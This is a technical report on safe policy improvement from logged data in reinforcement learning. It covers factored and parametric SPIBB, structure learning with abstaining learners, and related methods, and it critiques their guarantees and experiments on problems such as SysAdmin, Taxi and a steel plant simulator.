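| SysAdmin, tabular | 50 | 37,600 |
| SysAdmin, factored | 10 | 111,000 |

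An informative guarantee at the tests' discount factor of 0.99 would require another 400-fold increase in the number of records. For SysAdmin, that means about 44 million per component, compared with the 10 used in the experiments.

With ten records, the estimate of a machine's 90% chance of staying up is typically off by about 9.5 percentage points. That was evidently accurate enough to choose among nine actions in SysAdmin. The theorem can't assume that such accuracy is enough, because it has to hold for every possible process, including ones where small errors do serious harm.

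An organisation would need a simulator to tune the threshold safely in this way, and if it had an accurate one, it could test the new policy in it directly. These tests also don't suggest a value that would carry over to other problems. The tabular threshold had to be five times as high in SysAdmin as in Taxi, while the factored threshold was half as high in SysAdmin as in Taxi. The formulas predict that SysAdmin would need a lower tabular threshold and a higher factored one than Taxi.

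The factored methods also had the correct dependency structure, which in practice someone would have to supply or learn from data, and all methods knew the reward function. The experiments therefore measure the benefit of a correct structure, but not the harm a wrong one could do. Checking record counts would not reveal a wrong structure, because a component with the wrong parents can still have many records.

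Both problems were also small enough for the algorithms to list every state, so the tests did not cover the much larger problems where factoring should save the most data.

### The steel plant

In *Safe Optimization of Steel Manufacturing with Reinforcement Learning*, Kosiorek (2020) tested these methods on a problem closer to industrial scale. The task, which opened this report, was to decide when to launch each ladle of steel in a simulated plant called the Steel Plant Model.

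*Steel Plant Model for Solving Logistic Bottlenecks with Advanced Plant Simulation* (Schrama, Merkenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes the simulator, which an engineering company and a software consultancy developed to find bottlenecks in real plants. The simulator tracks every ladle, crane and transfer car, draws processing times at random and includes breakdowns. In the paper's fictional example plant, most treatment steps take about half an hour, with a standard deviation of one to two minutes. A caster can slow down to wait for a late ladle, but if the sequence breaks, restarting takes 45 minutes.

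Kosiorek modelled the launch decision as an MDP so that a new policy could consider the ladles' positions. Simão summarises the study in his thesis and reports, without giving figures, that both tabular and factored SPIBB steadily improved on the simulator's built-in rule, with higher production and less idle time.

Kosiorek's own summary is less favourable to the factored methods. According to it, safe policy improvement needed fewer samples than methods that learn by exploring, and the results were especially promising with a highly random baseline, but the factored algorithms became "too computationally expensive". The two accounts could both be true if the factored methods worked on a reduced version of the plant and failed on a larger one. Since Kosiorek ran the experiments, it seems safest to conclude that computation was a serious obstacle, whatever improvement the factored methods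 achieved.

Planning with a factored model can take much more computation than planning with a tabular one. A tabular model needs to store only the transitions that occurred, so its size can't exceed the number of records. Multiplying a factored model's components can give a positive probability to every combination of next values, including many that never occurred. For a plant with twenty yes-or-no variables and four actions, ten years of one-minute records would give a tabular model at most 5.3 million transitions, while a full factored model could have 4.4 trillion.

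Shared equipment may also make a steel plant a poor match for the factored assumptions. If two ladles are waiting for the same crane, only one can move, so their next positions are not independent given the current state. Sharing also adds parents, because one ladle's progress depends on where the others are.

### When the baseline depends on something missing from the state

SPIBB has to look up the baseline's action probabilities in each state, so the state must contain whatever the baseline uses. The launch rule uses the time since the last launch. Simão explains that adding this time to the state could make the problem much larger, even though the new policy might not need it. If a clock tracked the time from 0 to 59 minutes, there would be 60 times as many states. A factored model would need hardly any extra data, because the clock is already known to return to zero after a launch and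 otherwise go up by one. But the algorithm would still have to list all the additional states.

Leaving the clock out of the state creates a different problem. If the rule launches a ladle exactly every ten minutes and the recorded state contains no information about the time, the log shows a launch in one minute out of ten. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* estimates the baseline from such frequencies, which here would give a policy that launches with probability 0.1 every minute. Its launches would still be ten minutes apart on average, but 27% would come within three minutes of the previous one and 12% after more than twenty. SPIBB would compare the new policy with this erratic imitation, which could perform much worse than the real rule.

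The estimated effects of a launch would also be misleading. Every launch in the log followed a ten-minute gap, but the model would use those records to predict what happens after a launch at any time. Collecting more data would not correct the error. The problem would be less severe in a real plant, where the ladles' positions provide part of the missing information, since a ladle launched a minute ago is still near the start.

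Strict SPIBB can't improve a deterministic rule, yet Simão reports that SPIBB improved on this one. One possible explanation is that the state omitted the time, so the rule looked random, sometimes launching and sometimes waiting with the ladles in the same positions. Alternatively, the improvement may have come mainly from the runs in which Kosiorek used more random baselines.

### When the baseline is only partly defined

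People who write rules by hand usually cover only the situations they expect. Simão reports that in the steel study, a small departure from the rule could therefore take the plant into a state where SPIBB had no baseline action to copy.

In principle, tabular SPIBB avoids such states if the baseline produced the log. It takes only actions that the baseline sometimes takes in the same state, so it can reach only states that the baseline can reach. Factored SPIBB can choose actions that the baseline never took, so it may reach such states.

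Tabular methods can also lose their protection when the state leaves out information. If the state omits the clock, SPIBB might launch a second ladle three minutes after the first, because the log contains launches from what looks like the same state. Two ladles would then be travelling close together, which never happens under the ten-minute rule, and the rule might not specify what to do next.

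One remedy is to specify a fallback action for every uncovered state. The guarantee would then apply to the rule combined with a fallback that nobody has tried in those states. Simão instead recommends modelling the process as an MDP early, so that engineers can define the original rule on the states the learning method will later use.

He also advises organisations to choose baselines that produce more varied data if they plan to use offline learning, which fits Kosiorek's good results with a highly random baseline. In a working plant, random launches could interrupt the caster, losing 45 minutes of production. An engineer could reduce that risk by randomising only among launch times that seem about equally good, such as nine, ten and eleven minutes after the last launch.

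## Can the dependencies be learned from the same data?

Factored SPIBB needs the diagram as an input, and even an expert may not be able to draw it exactly for a system with many variables. In *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (2019), Simão and Spaan therefore try to find each variable's parents from the log. In two of their three test problems, their method needed far less data than tabular SPIBB, but more than Factored SPIBB with a correct diagram.

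More logged data cannalways reveal the dependencies. If the baseline took an action only when a variable had one particular value, the log contains no evidence about whether that variable affects the action's outcome. A careful method must then keep the baseline's choice, so it loses much of the advantage that factored methods have with deterministic baselines.

### Learners that may abstain

The method runs a separate learner for every combination of a state variable and an action. A ring of nine machines with ten actions has 90 of them. Each learner receives only the records of its own action and predicts only its own variable. For any given state, it returns either a probability distribution or "I do not know". The method then works as follows:

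1. Give each learner an allowed error of ε/|X| and an allowed failure probability of δ/(|X||A|), where |X| is the number of variables and |A| the number of actions.
2. For each state-action pair, query all the learners for that action.
3. If any of them abstains, bootstrap the pair.
4. Otherwise, multiply their distributions to predict the next state.
5. Optimise the policy as strict SPIBB does.

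If each variable's correct parents were already known, this would be Factored SPIBB with a separate network for each action, so it can't use records of one action to learn about another.

The learners come from the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework, developed for agents that explore. *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning* (Diuk, Li and Leffler, 2009) sets out its two requirements. With probability at least 1−δ, every prediction the learner makes must be accurate to within ε, even if an adversary chooses the inputs. The number of times the learner abstains must also stay below a limit polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

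When a learner abstains, an exploring agent can try the action and record the outcome. A fixed log gains no new records, so a learner may have to abstain on the same pair forever. The safety guarantee uses only the accuracy requirement.

Simão and Spaan prove that if every learner meets this requirement, then with probability at least 1−δ, all predicted transition distributions at non-bootstrapped pairs have an error of at most ε. They reuse the tabular proof to get the same formula for ζ as before. The result therefore has the same gap as the Factored SPIBB theorem when the new policy reaches states that the baseline never visited.

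The learners also require the maximum number of parents, d, as an input, and the theorem in Simão's thesis assumes that it is known. Every set of d variables is a candidate, and at least one candidate must contain all the true parents. If d is too low, there may be no such candidate, in which case the guarantee fails. Setting d too high greatly increases the computation needed for the search. With d = 3, nine variables give 84 candidate sets and twenty give 1,140. Raising d to 5 for the twenty variables gives 15,504.

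Diuk and colleagues (2009) call it an open question whether the structure can be learned efficiently under weaker assumptions. *Structure Learning in Ergodic Factored MDPs* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2011) presents an algorithm that does not need d. However, the algorithm is for agents that explore, and it assumes the process is ergodic, meaning that every state is reachable from every other under any policy. Someone with a fixed log can't explore, and a baseline that avoids whole regions of the state space violates the ergodicity assumption.

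### Structure Learning

Strehl, Diuk and Littman (2007) introduced the Structure Learning algorithm in *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs*. It relies on the fact that once a prediction takes all the true parents into account, adding other variables does not change it.

For example, in Diuk and colleagues' version of the ring of machines, a running machine has a 5% chance of failing at the next step if both its neighbours are up, and each neighbour that is down adds 30 percentage points. Machine 5 therefore stays up with probability 0.95, 0.65 or 0.35, depending on how many of machines 4 and 6 are down.

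To accept a candidate set in a given state, the algorithm applies two tests:

- **Count test.** It combines the candidate with each of the other sets in turn. For every combination, the log must contain at least m records of the action with those variables at their current values.
- **Agreement test.** The predictions from these combinations must differ from one another by at most a tolerance, ε₁.

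The set {4, 5, 6} passes the agreement test once there is enough data, because no other machine changes the prediction. The set {1, 4, 5} omits machine 6. Suppose machines 4 and 5 are up and machine 6 was up in 80% of the relevant records. The predicted probability that machine 5 stays up is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.89. Adding machine 6 to the set lowers this to 0.65 when machine 6 is down. The absolute differences for the two outcomes, machine 5 up or down, sum to 0.48, so {1, 4, 5} fails if ε₁ is 0.2, the value Simão and Spaan used for this problem.

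When machine 6 is up, the difference is only 0.12. A test confined to that state would accept the wrong set, and the prediction error would exceed the theory's limit, which is about 0.011 per component for nine machines and ε = 0.1.

### The k-meteorologists algorithm

Diuk and colleagues introduce their algorithm with the example of a newcomer to a town that has k weather forecasters. Each morning the newcomer notes each forecaster's predicted chance of rain, and each evening whether it rained. Over time, the newcomer can tell from these notes which forecaster is best. In the learning problem, each candidate set of parents corresponds to a forecaster.

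The score is the squared error (p − z)², where p is the forecast probability that machine 5 stays up and z is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The true probabilities have the lowest average score. In the example above, forecasts that use machine 6 have an average score of about 0.084, and forecasts that ignore it have an average score of about 0.098.

The algorithm compares every pair of candidate sets on the records where their forecasts differ. After c such disagreements, it discards the set with the larger accumulated error. It abstains from predicting unless all the remaining sets have at least m records for the current state and their forecasts agree.

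The number c has to be large because single outcomes are noisy. Even with exact forecasts from both sets, the set that leaves out machine 6 would still be ahead about one time in six after 50 records, and almost never after 2,000. Simão and Spaan used c = 2,000 for Taxi and SysAdmin and c = 300 for their third problem.

The k-meteorologists algorithm can pool more data than Structure Learning because it never has to combine two candidate sets. With d = 3, each of its counts involves three variables, while Structure Learning may need counts for six. Diuk and colleagues prove that the algorithm's number of abstentions grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidate sets, whereas the known bound for Structure Learning grows with the square of that number. They also prove that no algorithm for the general forecasting problem can improve on this growth rate.

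Simão and Spaan write the error as (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the candidate gave to the value that occurred. For yes-or-no variables this is the same as the score above, but for variables with more than two values it can favour the wrong parents. Suppose a variable has five values, and its usual value has a probability of 0.98 or 0.86, depending on a parent that is on half the time. The other four values are equally likely. Perfect forecasts that use the parent have an average error of 0.0837, which is higher than the 0.0827 for forecasts that ignore it. Adding up the squared errors for all five values would fix this. In Taxi, where rows and columns have five values, the flaw does no harm to variables whose next value is certain given their parents.

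### Results on three problems

Simão and Spaan tested both algorithms on Taxi, a SysAdmin ring of nine machines, and Stock-Trading, a simulated market with three sectors and two stocks in each. They compared the algorithms with tabular SPIBB and with Factored SPIBB using the correct diagram. As in their earlier tests, the baselines were randomised versions of the best policy, and every method knew the rewards.

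In Stock-Trading, Factored SPIBB found the best possible policy with about 50 trajectories. The k-meteorologists version needed 200, and tabular SPIBB needed 10,000. Learning the structure therefore took four times as much data, but still only a fiftieth of what the tabular method needed. Simão and Spaan report a similar pattern for SysAdmin.

A rough calculation for SysAdmin shows where the savings come from. It assumes d = 3 and a log that covers all settings evenly, and uses the thresholds from the experiments:

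| Method | Variables in each count | Settings | Threshold | Records needed per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagram | 3 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| k-meteorologists | 3 | 8 | 10 | 80, plus enough to discard wrong sets |
| Structure Learning | up to 6 | 64 | 10 | 640 |
| Tabular | 9 | 512 | 100 | 51,200 |

The k-meteorologists algorithm needs most of its data to discard the wrong sets. It needs at least 2,000 records of an action before any pair of sets can reach 2,000 disagreements. If all ten actions were equally common, that would take 500 trajectories of 40 steps. In the experiments, the number of missing parents stayed high for small logs and then dropped suddenly. Simão and Spaan attribute the drop to all the learners reaching the required number of disagreements at about the same log size.

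In Taxi, both versions did slightly worse than tabular SPIBB, which does not look for structure. Simão and Spaan explain that a dynamic Bayesian network does not suit this problem well, and that learning the structure is useful when d is much smaller than the number of variables, which is only four in Taxi.

In Taxi with d = 2, the sets {row, column} and {passenger, destination} together cover the whole state, so the count test requires Structure Learning to have m records of the exact state-action pair, just as tabular SPIBB does. Its threshold was 20, compared with 10 for the tabular method. The same requirement applies with d = 3. With d = 4, the only candidate set contains all four variables, so records from different states cannot be pooled.

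A correct diagram did help in Taxi because it can give each variable and action its own number of parents, and moves need fewer parents than drop-offs. The learners apply one limit on the number of parents to every variable and action, and the most complicated action determines that limit.

The k-meteorologists version also needed more data than Structure Learning to beat the Taxi baseline, because it had to accumulate 2,000 disagreements before discarding a set. Neither algorithm was best on all three problems, and their settings varied widely. Structure Learning's tolerance, for example, was 0.01 in Taxi, 0.20 in SysAdmin and 0.30 in Stock-Trading. As before, Simão and Spaan tuned the settings by experiment, which requires a simulator.

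The evidence for safety is also weaker than in their earlier study, because they repeated each test 50 times instead of 1,000. If a method produced a disastrous policy from 1% of logs, 50 repetitions would have a 61% chance of including no such policy.

### What a missing parent does

Suppose the learned model for machine 5 leaves out machine 6. It then predicts the same probability, 0.89, whether machine 6 is up or down. This is an average weighted by how often machine 6 was up in the log. It fits the baseline's past results well, but it is too optimistic if the new policy leaves machine 6 down more often. The new policy may well do that, because in this model rebooting machine 6 does nothing to protect machine 5.

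An unnecessary parent does less harm than a missing one. The predictions remain correct, but the table has more rows and each row has fewer records. When in doubt, it is therefore safer to include a variable than to leave it out.

For machine 6, the log contains both values of the missing parent, so enough data would reveal the mistake. The problem is worse when the baseline has removed the variation. Suppose the steel plant's rule launches a ladle only when the crane is free, and the ladle reached the first station on time in 950 of the 1,000 logged launches. If the crane were busy, the true chance of arriving on time would be 10%.

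A model without the crane as a parent predicts 0.95 in both cases. For a launch with a busy crane, the error summed over the two outcomes is 1.7 out of a maximum of 2. The estimate appears very reliable because it is based on 1,000 records, and another million launches under the same rule would not correct it. Waiting for the crane would not improve the predicted outcome, so the optimiser would not favour it.

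Such a prediction breaks the first step of the safety proof, that every learner that doesn't abstain is accurate, and the rest of the proof depends on that step. If the learner predicts 0.95 for a busy crane, the pair is not bootstrapped and its transition error can be far above ε, so the formula for ζ no longer bounds the loss.

Both algorithms avoid this mistake if they run as designed. In a state with a busy crane, Structure Learning has to check sets that include the crane. It finds no launches with the crane busy, so it abstains. The k-meteorologists algorithm keeps the sets that include the crane because they predict the recorded launches as well as any others. These sets have no data for a busy crane, so it also abstains.

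However, the tests did not follow the design exactly. When comparing predictions, Simão and Spaan's version of Structure Learning skips settings that never occurred in the log. They report that it could not otherwise learn the structure of Taxi, where some settings never occur. As a side effect, the learned structure sometimes got worse as the log grew. Small logs left out many settings, and larger ones added settings with too few records, which made the learner abstain again.

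Skipping these settings preserves the guarantee if the count test still makes the learner abstain whenever a combined set has fewer than m records for the current state. This is because one of the combined sets contains all the true parents, and the agreement test keeps the final prediction close to the one from that set. But if settings with no records also pass the count test, the learner can predict 0.95 for a busy crane. Simão and Spaan's description fits either version, so the theorem may not cover the one they tested.

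The k-meteorologists tests raise a similar concern. For SysAdmin, the reported tolerance is 0.00 to two decimal places. Diuk and colleagues' algorithm counts a disagreement only when forecasts differ by at least half the tolerance. If Simão and Spaan used a similar rule, even tiny chance differences would have counted. The algorithm could then discard a set that includes the crane after 2,000 disagreements due to chance, and the remaining sets would all give the same wrong answer.

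### The cost of abstaining

Abstaining protects the plant in the crane example, but it also blocks safe changes. In the earlier two-machine example, predicting the untried reboot of machine B relied on knowing that machine A has no effect on B. A learner cannot establish this from the log alone, because the baseline rebooted B only while A was down. Without the diagram, the learner has to treat machine A like the crane and abstain.

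An action never tried in a particular state can still qualify there. The k-meteorologists algorithm needs m records of the action for the current values of each remaining candidate set, but these records can come from different states. For example, with d = 2, it could predict the action's effect in a state where three variables are all on if the log contains enough examples of the action with each pair of them on. A rule that takes the action only when a particular one of the three is off would never produce the examples for pairs that include that variable.

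The experiments did not test this, since every baseline had some chance of taking every action. Factored SPIBB succeeded with a deterministic baseline because it used information in the diagram that may be impossible to learn from such a baseline's log.

An engineer can often supply part of that information without drawing the whole diagram. If the engineer is sure that machine A doesn't affect machine B's reboot, the learner can drop all candidate sets that include A for that outcome. If the crane is known to matter for launches, the learner can search only the sets that include it. Each statement reduces the search, but a wrong one can rule out the true parents.

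All these algorithms can also choose only among variables that the log records. If the operator checks whether the crane is free but the log doesn't record this, no candidate set can include that variable. Tabular SPIBB has the same problem.

Some logs consist of raw observations, such as camera images, without identified variables. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) notes that many methods that use factored structure need the factored representation in advance, and studies how to learn state variables that an agent can control independently. A safe policy improvement method built on learned variables would also have to account for errors in those variables.

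### Evaluating a policy with a learned structure

*Off-policy Model-based Learning under Unknown Factored Dynamics* (Hallak, Schnitzler and colleagues, 2015) uses learned dependencies for a different task, which is to estimate the value of a proposed new policy from the baseline's log.

The G-SCOPE algorithm builds each variable's set of parents one variable at a time. It starts with an empty set and measures how much each possible addition would change the predicted distribution, using only settings with enough records. It adds the variable that makes the largest difference and repeats until the remaining differences are small or the data run out. It then simulates the proposed policy in the resulting model.

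This avoids listing every set of d variables, and the user doesn't need to know d. Computing time grows with the square of the number of variables. The model also adapts to the amount of data, since a small log supports only a few parents.

G-SCOPE can miss variables that matter only in combination. Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and all four combinations of switch positions are equally common. Knowing the position of one switch leaves the chance that the light is on at 50%, so G-SCOPE would add neither. The other two algorithms test whole sets of variables and could find the pair. Hallak and colleagues assume that such cases don't occur and that important parents have a clearly larger effect than any non-parent.

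Under these assumptions, they prove a bound on the error in the estimated value. The bound depends on how much more often the proposed policy encounters each setting of a variable's parents than the baseline did. This is less demanding than comparing whole states, because two policies can visit different states and still produce the same parent settings. But if the proposed policy produces a setting the baseline never produced, the bound can become infinite, as it would for launches with a busy crane.

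The bound is also very loose. For twenty binary variables with four parents each and 200 steps, it falls below the largest possible value only if the algorithm requires hundreds of billions of records for each setting.

In practice, G-SCOPE did well with small logs. Hallak and colleagues tested it on three kinds of problem, always with a baseline that chose actions uniformly at random:

| Problem | Size | Result |
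|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 500 states | About as accurate as with the correct parents, and more accurate with very few trajectories |
| Random factored problems | 20 yes-or-no variables, about a million states | Slightly less accurate than with the correct parents, using 20 or 200 trajectories |
| Space Invaders | 1,024 bits of game memory | Much more accurate than the two model-free methods, using 40 or 200 trajectories |

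In Space Invaders, the two model-free methods did no better than always predicting a value of zero. G-SCOPE's result comes from only five trials, but it is encouraging because nobody knows the true parents, or even whether the game's memory fits the factored assumptions.

G-SCOPE matched the correct structure in Taxi, where Simão and Spaan's learners did worse than ignoring the structure. G-SCOPE estimates the value of one policy, and a rough model can get that value approximately right because errors in different states may cancel. Safe policy improvement needs every prediction that the optimiser may use to be accurate, so Simão and Spaan's learners abstain until they have much more data. The random baseline also made G-SCOPE's task easier, since the log contained every action in many different situations.

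A model that evaluates one policy accurately may still be unsafe for choosing a policy, because of the optimizer's curse. Hallak and colleagues trained their test policies in the simulator, so the policies were unrelated to the errors in the estimated model.

One remedy is to split the log, as high-confidence policy improvement does, and Simão suggests using Hallak and colleagues' method for the evaluation. This would expose many overestimates due to chance. It would not help with the crane, because neither part contains a launch while the crane was busy, and a model learned from either part would predict a 95% chance of arriving on time.

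## What other kinds of known structure reduce the data needed?

People who can't draw a dependency diagram may still know that many state-action pairs share an unknown probability, or which outcomes an action can have. Engelen and colleagues use both kinds of knowledge to pool records from state-action pairs that share unknown probabilities and to remove actions that can't be optimal whatever the probabilities are. On some of their test problems, each technique cut the data needed by a factor of about 100. However, pooling made the worst runs worse.

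### Pooling pairs with the same formulas

Their model is a parametric MDP, whose transition probabilities are formulas instead of numbers. For example, a robot on a slippery grid moves in the chosen direction with an unknown probability p and slips in each of the other three directions with probability (1−p)/3. The parameter p is the same everywhere on the grid. For every move, the model lists the possible next cells and the formula for the probability of reaching each one.

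Parametric SPIBB treats two state-action pairs as equivalent if their transitions have the same set of formulas, and it adds up the records of equivalent pairs:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = Σ N(q, b, q′) / Σ N(q, b)

The lower sum runs over all pairs (q, b) equivalent to (s, a). The upper sum runs over the transitions from those pairs that have the same formula as the transition from s to s′. A pair is bootstrapped only if its pooled count, given by the lower sum, is below the threshold m.

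Suppose the log of a five-by-five grid, with cells numbered row by row, contains these records:

| Move | Records | Went in the chosen direction |
|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 7 | 12 | 9 |
| Up from cell 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Left from cell 18 | 18 | 13 |
| Down from cell 13 | 0 | – |

With a threshold of 30, tabular SPIBB would bootstrap all four pairs. Parametric SPIBB has a pooled count of 50 and estimates p as 36/50 = 0.72 for all of them, including the move that the robot never tried. Each slip gets a probability of 0.28/3, or about 0.093. (The method requires a different formula for each transition from a pair, and the three slips share one. Engelen and colleagues handle this by adding an intermediate "slipped" state, from which the three directions are equally likely.)

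The saving is large when a few parameters govern many state-action pairs. The grid has 100 such pairs, and with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the tighter tabular bound of 2023 requires about 2,860 records of each, or 286,000 steps spread evenly across them. If all 100 pairs had matching formulas, we would need to estimate only one probability, and about 880 records from anywhere on the grid would give the same accuracy.

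Some state-action pairs may depend on p and still not match. If bumping into a wall leaves the robot where it is, a robot in the top-left corner that tries to go up stays put with probability p + (1−p)/3, because slipping left also leaves it there. This pair has different formulas from a move in the middle of the grid, so their data isn't pooled.

Engelen and colleagues show why the alternative, estimating each parameter from all the records that involve it, is difficult. Suppose one action succeeds with probability x and another with probability y, while a third leads to one state with probability x and to another with probability y. If the first two actions succeeded every time in the log, the estimates of x and y are both 1, and the third action's probabilities add up to at least 2.

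Engelen and colleagues argue that SPIBB's safety proof still applies, since pooling only merges identical experiments. This is a good argument that the pooled estimates are accurate. But it has the same gap as the Factored SPIBB theorem, because pooling can make an action count as well sampled in a state where the baseline never took it.

Pooling also relies on the declared formulas being right. Suppose the robot moves as intended 90% of the time in most of the grid but only 50% of the time in one icy corner that supplies a tenth of the records. As the log grows, the pooled estimate approaches 0.86, which is far too high for the icy corner.

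### Formulas compared with diagrams

A dynamic Bayesian network would fit the slippery grid badly. If its variables are the robot's row and column, exactly one of them changes at each step when the robot is not next to a wall, so their next values are not independent. With p = 0.75, a robot that tries to go right changes column with probability 0.83 and row with probability 0.17. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives a 14% chance each of a diagonal move and of no move, neither of which can happen. The network's graph also can't represent the fact that the robot slips as often when trying to go up as when trying to go right.

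The diagram works better than parametric SPIBB for the network of computers. Parametric SPIBB compares distributions over whole states. The formula for rebooting machine B depends on whether machine A is up, because that changes A's chance of being up at the next step. The method therefore can't combine evidence about A from one set of records with evidence about B from another, as the factored model did to predict 0.855. One could write that probability as a product of two parameters, but parametric SPIBB only checks whether formulas match.

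If all eight machines in the ring were identical, rotating the ring would leave the formulas unchanged. Pooling would then reduce the 2,304 separate estimates to at most 292, which is still far more than the 72 components of the factored model.

The two methods therefore differ in which untried actions they can evaluate. Factored SPIBB needs a matching record for each variable, and these can come from different states. Parametric SPIBB needs records of at least one state-action pair whose formulas all match, but that pair can involve a different action. On the slippery grid, data from a deterministic rule that only moves right or up would still provide evidence about moving left. The experiments did not test this, because every baseline had some chance of taking every action.

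### Removing actions without any data

The second technique, game-based pruning, requires no records. It treats chance as a player in a game and computes two values for every state. The worst-case value assumes that chance always picks the most harmful of the possible next states, and the best-case value assumes that it always picks the most helpful:

worst(s) = maxₐ min over s′ of [ R(s, a) + γ worst(s′) ]

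best(s) = maxₐ max over s′ of [ R(s, a) + γ best(s′) ]

The value of an optimal policy lies between the worst-case and best-case values, whatever the true probabilities are. An action is therefore not worth taking if its best-case value is below the state's worst-case value, because the decision-maker can secure at least that much by choosing another action.

Suppose γ = 0.95 and a state has three actions, each with two possible next states whose values are known:

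| Action | Reward now | Values of possible next states | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 or 16 | 11.4 | 15.2 |
| B | 1 | 4 or 10 | 4.8 | 10.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 or 20 | 0 | 19 |

Action A guarantees 11.4 and B can earn at most 10.5, so pruning removes B. Action C stays because it might earn 19. The method ignores probabilities, so it would keep C even if the chance of earning 19 were one in a million.

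This requires knowing the rewards and the graph, meaning which next states are possible after each action. Including an impossible transition is harmless, because it can only lower the worst cases and raise the best cases, so pruning removes fewer actions. Omitting a possible one can be serious. For example, if A could also break the machine and the graph omits this, A's guarantee is false and pruning may remove a better action.

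Pruning removes actions that cannot be optimal and needs no logged data, whereas the shield of Galesloot and colleagues uses logged data to remove dangerous actions. Pruning can therefore keep a dangerous action if its possible reward is high enough.

Pruning helps SPIBB because strict SPIBB must copy the baseline's probability for any action with few records, even an obviously poor one. Once B is pruned, its probability can go to a better action. But B has only been proven worse than the best alternative. If C has a 10% chance of leading to the state worth 20, it is worth 1.9, less than B's worst case of 4.8. Moving B's probability to C would make the baseline worse, and a guarantee relative to that altered baseline would be weaker than one relative to the original.

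Engelen and colleagues also propose a more exact form of pruning that uses the formulas. Suppose one action reaches a goal with probability p and another, otherwise identical, with probability p². Their best and worst cases are the same, because either action might succeed or fail. But p is greater than p² for every p between 0 and 1, so the second action is never better. A logic solver can search for parameter values that would make an action worth taking, and if none exist, the action can be pruned.

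Using a solver to check which state-action pairs can be pruned is currently too slow. On the 25-state grid, one solver took six hours to show that a single pair could not be pruned, and another had not finished after 12 hours. At six hours each, checking all 100 pairs would take 25 days. Engelen and colleagues used the solvers' default settings and think a better encoding might help.

### Results on five problems

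The experiments compared standard SPIBB with pooling, with game-based pruning, and with the two methods combined, using 1,024 random seeds per problem. The threshold was 200 records, and rock-paper-scissors was also tested at 1,000.

| Problem | States | Unknown parameters | Effect of pooling | Effect of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | 1 | Over 100 times less data | None |
| Resource Gathering | 376 | 1 | Less data | None |
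| Rock-paper-scissors | 1,321 | 9 | Over 100 times less data | None |
| Taxi | 501 | 300 | Less data | Up to about 100 times less |
| Pac-Man | 498 | 0 | None | Up to about 100 times less |

In rock-paper-scissors, the player faces a biased opponent for 20 rounds. The opponent's move depends only on what the player did in the previous round, so after the first round there are three distributions to learn. A tabular method has to learn a separate distribution for each of nearly 4,000 state-action pairs. In Resource Gathering, the agent collects gems and gold on a grid, and every square with an enemy has the same unknown chance of an attack.

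The Taxi and Pac-Man results are less informative about real applications. Pac-Man has no unknown parameters, so one could compute the best policy from its model without data. Engelen and colleagues include it only to demonstrate pruning. Taxi's 300 parameters describe only where a run starts, so its model specifies what every action does. In both cases, the techniques saved data that someone with the full model wouldn't have needed. The results still show that pruning can remove many useless actions when only the graph and rewards are known.

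### When one wrong estimate affects many decisions

With pooling, some runs in Taxi, Resource Gathering and rock-paper-scissors produced policies worse than the baseline. Standard SPIBB had this problem too, but the losses in the worst 10% and worst 1% of runs were larger with pooling. Engelen and colleagues explain that pooling makes a wrong estimate affect many state-action pairs.

This can happen in rock-paper-scissors, for example, against an opponent who plays the move that would have beaten the player's previous one with probability 0.4, and each of the others with probability 0.3. The best reply earns only 0.1 points per round on average. With 200 records of what the opponent does after the player chose rock, there is roughly a one in six chance that a wrong reply has the highest estimated reward. With pooling, this mistake affects every round that follows a rock, whereas in a tabular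 model it affects only one state.

This explanation applies less clearly to Taxi, because an error in the estimated starting positions should not change which way to drive afterwards.

In response, Engelen and colleagues first argue that a higher threshold suppresses the effect and still saves data. Their test with 1,000 records in rock-paper-scissors supports this claim. The claim also fits the calculation, in which the chance of favouring the wrong reply falls to about 1%.

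Every observed loss was also within the allowed ζ, but these limits are too high for that to be evidence of safety. For δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 200, the calculated ζ is about 2,895 in Taxi and 41 in rock-paper-scissors. Under the usual Taxi rules, a delivery earns 20 points, each step costs 1, and an illegal pick-up or drop-off costs 10. With γ = 0.95, a policy that made an illegal move at every step would have a value of −200, and no policy could have a value above 20. The largest possible loss in Taxi is therefore 220, and the allowed loss is about 13 times that.

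In rock-paper-scissors, total scores lie between −20 and 20, so no policy can fall short of another by 41 points. Raising the threshold to 1,000 lowers ζ to about 19. This is still uninformative because always choosing the worst reply loses only about 0.1 points per round on average, so expected scores range from roughly −2 to 2.

Their choice of threshold makes this almost unavoidable. For a problem of Taxi's size and a threshold of 200, the first term of their formula for ζ is about 1.6Vmax/(1−γ). This exceeds the largest possible difference, 2Vmax, for any discount factor above about 0.21. Their results therefore show that pooling saves data on average but leads to larger losses in unlucky runs, and the guarantee does not limit those losses.

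### Structure learned by a world model

Parametric SPIBB needs someone to write down the formulas. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) instead studies structure that a neural network learns from raw observations such as game screens. The network is a learned simulator, or world model, that compresses each observation into a compact state and predicts the reward and the next compact state.

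Compression can hide differences that matter only under a new policy. In a small test maze, the agent enters one of two corridors, the second with probability 0.2. At the end of either corridor, going right earns 1 point. Going up earns a large reward in the first corridor but loses nine times as many points in the second. While the agent always goes right, the two ends have the same value, so the network may represent them as a single state. An agent that discovers the large reward and starts going up in both corridors will lose points on average.

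Delgrange and colleagues limit this risk by restricting each update to policies close to the current one. For any action, the new probability divided by the old one must stay between 2−C and C, where C is slightly above 1. Let D be the largest such ratio in an update. If D is below 1/γ, they prove that

V(π) − V(πb) ≥ [ V̂(π) − V̂(πb) ] − ζ

where πb is the current policy, V̂ is the value in the world model, and

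ζ = L(E_R/γ + K·E_P) · [ 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1−γ) ]

Here L is the average length of an episode, E_R and E_P are the average errors in predicting rewards and transitions, and K measures how sharply values can differ between nearby compact states. Better predictions therefore strengthen the guarantee. The errors are averaged over the situations the current policy encounters, so the model can be inaccurate in situations that policy rarely reaches.

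The permitted changes are small. With γ = 0.95, D must be below about 1.053, so an action's probability can rise from 0.20 to at most 0.21 in one update. A probability of zero stays at zero, so a deterministic policy cannot change.

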